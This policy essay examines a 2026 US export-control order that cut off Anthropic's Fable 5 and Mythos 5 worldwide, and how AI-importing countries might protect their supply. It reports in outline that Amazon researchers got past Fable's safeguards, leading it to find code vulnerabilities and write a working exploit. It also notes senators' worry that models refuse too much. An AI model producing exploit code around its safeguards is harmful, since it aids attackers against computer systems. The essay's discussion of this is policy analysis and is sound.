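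Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm this to Congress in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the decision to the government's own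 evaluation of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it used export controls only after the company refused. Stan reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon said in October that the controls followed within two hours of that refusal.

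Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found some vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

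Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government has published no comparable evidence. Officials may also have worried more about what the technique might make possible next than about what it had already produced. But before the launch, Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved the release, which would mean it reversed its position within three days.

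### How the controls ended

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Slaughter and May put the number of approved American organisations and agencies at more than 100. The controls on Fable 5 remained, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That made some sense, because a short list of vetted users can make up for weaker filters.

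The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, and users around the world regained access to Fable the next day. Restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

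An ordinary export licence would set out such conditions in a document, but here the public knows them mainly from the company's own list. In August, five Democratic senators asked what authority lets officials demand changes to a model under threat of export controls, and how officials record those demands (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which regulators did not have in June, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack, and was easy to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for new abilities because weaker models could do the same things.

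### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China. For the June letter to be lawful, four things had to be true:

1. The models are technology or software that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers.
2. People who use a hosted model receive that technology or software.
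3. The risk that Lutnick cited justifies a licence for every country.
4. The department may impose this control without a public rule.

A model's weights are the easiest part to class as technology, because whoever has them can run the model. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick named the models themselves, which the department had never treated as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

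The main difficulty is whether users of a hosted model receive anything controlled, since its weights, design and source code stay on the provider's servers. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It had also told companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software in the cloud is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

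The government has not published a full legal argument, so lawyers have had to guess at one. It could argue that letting customers use a model amounts to releasing it, because they can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with the example of object code, the form of a program that machines run. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation is unlikely to make a chatbot's answers a release. This argument applies less well to customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

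The government could instead focus on the models' answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves count as controlled technology. This avoids the question of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But most of Fable's answers are unrelated to attacks, and Lutnick restricted the models rather than any type of output. Rozenshtein concludes that a blanket ban would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

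The worldwide reach is also hard to justify. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order also covered Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice that the law requires for such controls.

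Anthropic had a possible defence in the exception for published software, but the exception fits poorly because the company could hardly argue both that its software was widely available and that customers never received it.

Other laws would not have solved the problem. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. BIS could have published a control on any model with certain abilities, so that every developer would have known which models were covered. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items, but BIS would first have to show that a model is a controlled item.

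### The customer lawsuit

Legion, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a small company cannot regain ground lost in such a fast-moving market. A judge might have doubted "existential", since an interruption of weeks rarely destroys a software company that can switch to another model. Legion's lawyers also argued that the department had exceeded its powers.

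No judge ruled on either point. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. One of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, complied and negotiated, understandably, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. As a result, no ruling prevents the government from sending another such letter.

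### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the model to partners that the government approved. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

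OpenAI said it believed in broad access and had limited the preview at the government's request. CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the administration had lifted the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

With GPT-5.6, officials relied on a request, and nobody reported a licence requirement. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic face export controls after refusing a request. In July Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict the models of companies that did not follow the path set out in the June order, according to S&P Global. HSF Kramer had already asked how voluntary the June framework could be, given that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and still faced export controls.

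The White House announced that the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) adds that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. Large firms can therefore design models and tests around rules that smaller competitors have never seen. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

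| Subject | What is public | What the government had not published by mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 June letter | Its wording, which Bloomberg obtained | The technical assessment behind it |
| The return of Mythos 5 | The exemption for approved organisations | How officials chose them |
| The GPT-5.6 preview | The approximate number of companies | How officials chose them |
| "Covered frontier models" | The definition depends on hacking ability | The threshold, which is classified |
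| The voluntary framework | Its purpose and the 30-day preview | Its text, the models it covers, and whether developers may share them with foreign governments |

Officials can reasonably keep the hacking tests secret, because publishing them would help developers train their models to pass and show attackers what officials fear. That reasoning does not justify hiding the appeal procedure, the deadline for a decision or the name of the official who decides.

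### Bills, the September accord and Anthropic's pause

In July, the Congressional Research Service listed two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before release, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. The five senators who wrote in August want a law that gives companies clear standards and a way to contest decisions. Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

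The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Companies have until 31 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord does not settle who may use the models.

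On 30 November Dario Amodei announced, in a second part to his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic had voluntarily paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

In June Anthropic had defended its filters as good enough for general sale, while admitting they were imperfect. That defence is compatible with the pause if new models are more dangerous, because the same gap in a filter would then allow more harm. Unlike Lutnick's letter, the pause treats Americans and foreigners alike. But if Anthropic keeps giving its newest models to chosen partners, as it did in April, a company will again decide which hospitals and banks get them.

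### What each comparison would have prescribed in June

| Comparison | What it would have prescribed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public utility | Notice, published reasons and an appeal; block the unsafe use and keep serving everyone else | Every customer lost both models at once, and nobody had a formal appeal |
| Chips | A published technical threshold, with refusals aimed mainly at China and countries under arms embargoes | A licence requirement for every country, on two named models from one company |
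| Arms | Approval for each foreign buyer, with easier terms for close allies; normal sales at home | Approval for every foreigner, no easier terms for allies, and no sales at home either |
| Nuclear material | Inspection of the developer, by an international body, before anyone got the model | National officials tested the model before release, then restricted it anyway |

The letter's wording is closest to arms law. Lutnick required approval for foreign buyers everywhere and for foreign staff, and he later approved organisations by name. But an arms maker has few customers and knows who they are, so a rule about foreigners does not stop its sales at home.

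The electricity comparison fits how access was restored. Mythos 5 returned first to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, much as a power company reconnects hospitals before houses after a storm.

The government's complaint was that Fable had a defect, and none of the four comparisons accounts for that. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so a criminal in Ohio could have used it as easily as one in Moscow. If Sacks was right about the danger, barring only foreigners was too little, and the public was protected mainly because Anthropic could not carry out the order as written. If Anthropic was right, there was little to protect anyone from. Either way, nationality was the wrong test. When a car has faulty brakes, the regulator wants every car repaired, whoever the driver is. Anthropic described the order as a recall of a commercial product. Under a recall law, regulators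 would have considered how bad the defect was and whether similar products shared it, and on Anthropic's evidence several did.

### Criticism of the order

RUSI places the order in a wider trend it calls securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics. It accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects that a few people now decide who may use these models, on terms outsiders cannot see. Each company also has to bargain alone, which leaves it weak if it is already in dispute with the government. On 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI each obtained approval for a different list of partners, which supports this point. RUSI also worries that the attention to frontier models distracts from basic security, such as protection against phishing.

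Rasser argues that the United States has no trusted, standard procedure for evaluating a security claim about a model, so officials rely on emergency controls and private pressure. He wants Congress to create an agency to review AI security, with emergency powers written for the purpose and, eventually, mutual recognition with allies' agencies. He answers the usual objection, that industry would capture such an agency, by saying that capture already happened in June, when one company's untested claim led to the shutdown of another's product. His argument does not depend on Amazon having had bad motives, which would be surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

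Some people suspect the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order publicly, and Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later the administration limited GPT-5.6, so its concern about hacking seems to have extended beyond one company. Hostility could still be one reason it treated Anthropic more harshly.

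The senators argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They note that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the 12 June order, though this reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices. They also cite the July break-in by OpenAI agents, whose victim turned to a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. The obstacle in that case was the models' own safeguards, which the senators worry developers are making too strict for fear of the government.

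### The case for the order

The government had to decide quickly because a public rule would have taken months, and if a public model could help strangers break into computers, attackers might have needed only days. Kessler explained that an "is informed" letter does not require the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which a licence decision can need. Hosted access also makes a mistaken restriction easier to reverse than a mistaken release. Customers got Fable back after 18 days, while a release could lead to harm that nobody can undo, such as the theft of patients' records.

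According to the government, officials tried a request first. The executive order gave them no power to compel anyone, so when Anthropic refused, export law was the most readily available tool. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, though on the basis of independent assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions. The episode also led to better filters in Fable against the reported technique and a draft scale that the industry could use to assess future jailbreaks.

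The case for the order is weakest on the evidence. If eight other models could write the same exploit, the order did not deprive attackers of that ability. Even then, officials might reasonably have wanted a few days to check Amazon's report. That would justify the letter of 12 June, but keeping the order in force after the check was complete needed a different reason. Urgency also cannot explain why the rules for the next case were still secret in October.

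## Oil, gas and software licences: the view from countries that import AI

In June 2026 American officials worried about how strangers might use Fable 5, while foreign governments worried about how their banks and hospitals would cope without such models. Importers therefore compare AI with oil, natural gas and business software, which a country buys from abroad and cannot quickly replace if the seller proves unreliable. They seldom compare it with missiles or uranium, where the danger is what the buyer might do.

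Their argument runs:

1. Countries that import oil and gas depend on a few foreign suppliers for something they cannot quickly replace.
2. They protect themselves by buying from several suppliers, signing long contracts and keeping stocks.
3. Countries that import frontier AI depend on a few foreign suppliers in the same way.
4. So the same protections will work for AI.

The third premise is largely right. American developers produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and European developers, including British ones, only two, according to an EU strategy paper summarised in Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026). The conclusion is less certain, because some of the protections that work for fuel do not work for a hosted model.

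### Three ways an AI supplier can fail its customers

In *Import Imperatives*, written before the June order, Leicht sorts the risks to importing countries by severity. He wants governments to say which risk they are addressing, so that they don't build an expensive national system to solve a minor pricing problem.

The mildest risk is that the exporter overcharges, like a software company whose customers cannot easily leave. It could raise prices or drop the most capable version from next year's contract. Leicht's remedy is competition. Leicht argues that governments should avoid data-centre deals that tie them to one developer's models, and should pay for software that lets an office switch models. This is the most plausible of the remedies, since Windsurf already offered its customers more than 20 models from different companies.

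A worse risk is short supply. Leicht compares exporters to OPEC, the group of oil producers that supports prices by holding back output. A chip that serves users in Warsaw can also serve users in Texas or help train the next model, so a provider short of capacity may serve foreigners last. It can also blame the poor service on a technical problem that customers cannot check. Leicht recommends buying from data centres in many places, such as Norway, the Gulf states and the importer's own territory, and building some domestic capacity despite the cost. But these data centres may all run models from the same three American companies, so using many locations protects against a local chip shortage much more than against a US government decision to restrict access.

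The gravest risk is a complete cut-off. Leicht compares it to Russia stopping most of its gas deliveries to the European Union in 2022, after supplying about 45% of the bloc's imported gas the year before. He thinks no country can remove this risk entirely, because one that ran its whole economy on domestic AI would be "broke by the time wartime comes around". He proposes protecting the essentials instead. Security agencies would run models in guarded domestic data centres under special contracts, and close allies would keep a company such as France's Mistral, whose models are somewhat behind the frontier, in business as a shared fallback.

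Leicht expected a cut-off to be a last resort, because it would ruin the exporting country's reputation and its companies' business. The June order came soon afterwards, over an American dispute about one model's filters. Those consequences deter a government only if it considers its foreign customers.

### Why AI cannot be stockpiled

Members of the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 embargo, must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Europe got through the winter of 2022–23 partly because it had nearly filled its gas stores by November. These reserves give a country time to find another supplier.

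Nobody can build up a similar reserve of hosted AI, because a hospital cannot order in January the answers it will need in March.

A country can store two of the ingredients of AI, the weights of an open-weight model and the chips to run them. Oil keeps its quality for ten years in a salt cavern, but a stored model falls behind new ones within months, and the chips do within a few years. The reserve is useful, but the country has to keep replacing it.

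The June cut-off was also milder than a gas cut-off, because most customers could use an older or rival model until access resumed. Security specialists had the most to lose, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries.

### The G7 and the "trusted partners" idea

Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) quotes diplomats who described a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that shared access was in both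 sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology's potential should be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

Merz's remark fits the electricity analogy. A list of trusted partners is closer to arms licensing, so a country that asks to be on the list accepts that its neighbours may be left off.

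Washington lifted the controls for everyone on 30 June, which removed the immediate need for a list. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos while it used a less capable OpenAI model for security work. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that partners help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

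The later G7 talks were mainly about safety. France proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share incident reports, and its digital minister sought commitments at meetings in September and October. The United States would not join the other six in a joint statement, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), and an American official called the plan vague and feared bureaucracy. France intended to try again in December. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed a text in Paris on 9 November promising to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt a model. The text has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). These efforts would do little for a foreign hospital that lost access to its model next month.

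### Britain's request

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that the British government spent days asking Washington for an exemption, and that one source gave it "zero chance". American officials expected to lift the ban for every country or for none, and later lifted it for every country. The prime minister's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* also mentions reports that Britain was lobbying for a list of approved countries for future models.

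Britain then nearly lost access it already had. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for the reversal in October. Asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

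Testing gives Britain early warning of what a model can do, but it does not entitle a British bank to use the model. Ministers have called for more "sovereign AI capability", but the state-backed research laboratory announced in the spring has £40 million, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Leicht thinks an independent frontier model would cost about 10,000 times as much.

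### Australia's argument over building a model

Australia had already waited two months for the first version of Mythos when the June order came. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) argues that foreign power to switch off AI becomes a vulnerability once AI runs government services. It calls for foreign companies that build data centres in Australia to reserve part of the capacity for Australian use, and for a national model, even if it doesn't match the best. It cites France, whose models are good enough to run a government and are controlled by the French government.

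The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, replies that Australia has few advantages in building frontier models. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have spent heavily on domestic AI, and none has matched the leading American or Chinese models. The Centre would rather Australia argue in Washington for priority access and invest in minerals, data centres and specialised data. Capital Brief's *Australia has stronger AI bargaining chips than we realise* also favours using Australia's bargaining power over pursuing AI sovereignty.

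The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the national model is meant for the weeks after a cut-off and diplomacy for ordinary times. The Australian government has so far leaned towards bargaining. The defence minister, Richard Marles, called the export controls "teething problems", though he also wanted Australia to "build some agency". In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, defended welcoming data centres on Australian conditions, telling a Sydney audience "We can set the terms", Inside Story reports.

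### European money

France announced a further €655 million for national AI within about a week of the order, and referred to it explicitly, according to QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*. The EU took longer. On 25 November its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, presented plans for a fund of up to €50 billion to invest in AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies (WAM, *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing*, 2026). The sum is a target with no budget yet, and the Commission wants the fund running in 2028, according to CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum*.

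Five days later the EU's adviser on industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, delivered a plan with ten proposals, reported in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If his deadline is right, the fund will open after most of that time has passed. The plan aims to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), but it is mostly about getting AI into hospitals, factories and farms. Ding and Dafoe's work on electricity would support that policy. It also makes a reliable foreign supply more important, since a factory that has reorganised around AI has more to lose if it is cut off.

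### Data centres in return for access

Importers can offer things American companies need, above all electricity, land and quick permits. In an access-for-compute deal, a country hosts data centres and the developer promises to supply its government and firms. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht preferred this kind of integration to building rival models. He would have governments sign framework agreements that set the conditions for individual companies' contracts, because a standard subscription lets a young company change its prices and range of models at any time. Existing deals, such as OpenAI's Stargate projects with foreign governments, are mostly too small to supply a whole economy. The closest example was a technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which he says has stalled.

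The host country gives up electricity and grid capacity that its own industry also wants. The greater difficulty is that the contract binds the company but not its government. A signed agreement would not have allowed Anthropic to keep serving a Norwegian ministry in June, because Lutnick's letter made the service illegal without a licence. For an agreement to be useful, the US government would also have to sign it and promise notice before any restriction.

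Hosting a data centre helps an importing country only if the model's weights are stored there too. A government with the weights installed in its own secure data centre could keep using them because the developer could not reach them, just as Anthropic could not reach the copy of Claude that the Pentagon had installed. Developers will rarely agree to this, since the weights are their most valuable secret. Without the weights, a host country that seized the data centre would have the chips but no frontier model to run on them.

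### Open-weight models as a fallback

The cheapest precaution by far is to download a good open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. Holding a very large one in memory takes about 25 H100 chips, which would cost under $1 million at roughly $30,000 each, though serving a whole civil service would take many more.

Leicht objects that the supply of new open models may dry up. American companies find it hard to earn money from models they give away, and he thinks Chinese companies seem to be retreating from open release. A model downloaded today would still work, so the danger is gradual decline.

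That decline matters mainly in security. A tax office that uses a model to draft letters will hardly notice it. Leicht conceded to Reed that a short lag may also matter little in industrial research as long as a new product takes 24 months to reach the market. He expects the lag to matter more as factories automate and companies learn faster from each product.

### A joint allied model for $500 billion

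In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that it would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model. He warns that his figures show only the order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Winning public support, for example through cheaper electricity and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
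| Staff, including researchers hired from American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI firms | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, with invitations to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Spread over four years, the bill would be about half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. They could afford it, but their data centres are far behind. According to the EU plan, two American sites with 2.4 gigawatts between them will have more AI capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026, and the project would need more than twice as much. Leicht also told Reed that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion.

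The project would depend on American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold the Dutch machines and other supplies that American chip companies need. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. He admits that this would use the allies' best bargaining assets to protect a single risky project. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence, and it could offer one member a private deal to leave. He doubts that any treasury would pay for a venture with no clear customers, and concludes that the project probably won't happen.

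Leicht dismisses the cheaper version, a company that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that such a company won't help if America restricts its best models and those models are decisive, and that importing is cheaper if America doesn't restrict them. This argument is too simple, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to keep such a company as a fallback. A slightly weaker system would be adequate during a short interruption like the one in June, and a government can pay for one without expecting it ever to catch up.

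### American export packages and the Chinese alternative

The US government also wants to sell AI abroad. In October 2025, on President Trump's order, the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program to help groups of companies sell "full-stack" packages of chips, software, models and applications (Mintz, *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership*, 2025). In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that leading AI companies in partner countries could build on American technology, that a technology branch of the Peace Corps would help public services use it, and that the World Bank and American lenders would help with finance (Atlantic Council, *Allies and partners*).

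The programme follows the same reasoning as Huang's case for selling chips to China, that America gains when others depend on its products. But buyers also have to consider the June order. Asked about the contradiction, the State Department told Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, that American dominance and the protection of critical technology "are not mutually exclusive". Arms exporters have always pursued both. But the buyer of a fighter jet knows from the start that the product is controlled, whereas a bank in Kuala Lumpur that buys an ordinary AI service cannot know whether a classified test will make the next version unavailable to it. Malaysia has particular reason to be aware of this risk, because the Commerce Department required a licence for nearly all advanced chips going there 13 months after Trump announced a trade framework with the country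 in October 2025.

Critics of restriction argue that it sends such buyers to China. They are probably right about companies that want a cheap model they can keep, since many American firms have chosen Chinese models without being cut off from anything. The evidence suggests that allied governments respond differently. After the events of June, France and the EU promised money for European technology, while Canberra and London negotiated with Washington. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere, which gains from such promises, told Axios that the governments' attitude was "We'll build around what we can't". Leicht also advises importers to prefer America, but accepts that some will do well by playing the two suppliers off against each other. China's draft rules give importers a reason to be careful about relying on China as well as America.

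### Equal access and universal service across borders

India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026 and made equal access its theme. More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that calls for spreading AI's benefits and basic resources more widely, with a charter on its "democratic diffusion". The charter is voluntary, so it offers no remedy to a country that loses access to an AI service. Within India, the government widens access by renting chips to start-ups and researchers for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

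Lower-income countries have the least to bargain with. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht advises middle powers, which have factories, machines or minerals that AI companies need. He thinks poorer countries usually lack such assets. They have no lithography machines to withhold, and few can offer gigawatts of spare electricity when some of their own people have none.

Universal service within a country depends on a regulator with power over the company, and on other customers or taxpayers who cover the cost of customers who are expensive to serve. Neither exists for AI between countries. The postal system comes closest to an international duty to serve. Since 1874, members of the Universal Postal Union have had to deliver one another's letters at rates they agree together. The duty survives because every country both sends and receives mail. When the United States threatened to leave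 in 2019 over rates that favoured Chinese parcels, the members changed the rules to keep it in. An AI exporter such as the United States has much less to lose by leaving a similar arrangement, because few of its users depend on models hosted in importing countries such as Kenya.

Rich countries could pay instead. At the price in Britain's reported talks with OpenAI, about £29 a person a year, subscriptions for the roughly 650 million people in low-income countries would cost about $25 billion annually, an eighth or so of rich countries' total foreign aid in 2024. The actual cost would be lower because many of those people lack electricity or internet access, but the subscriptions would then miss the people who most need help.

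Money also may not secure supply in a shortage. In 2021 the international scheme COVAX bought Covid vaccines for poorer countries and relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer. When infections surged in India that spring, the government suspended most vaccine exports for months, and by the end of the year COVAX had delivered less than half of its planned two billion doses. Most governments would have done the same as India, and an American government short of chips would face the same pressure to serve its own citizens first.

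Under a narrower duty, the United States could promise foreign customers notice, published reasons and an appeal before it withdraws a service, except in emergencies. It could also promise not to cut off any model that has been on general sale for, say, six months. Comparable open-weight models usually exist by then, so the promise would do little harm to security. An importer would still have to wait for the newest models, but it could run a tax office or a clinic on an older one without keeping a backup.
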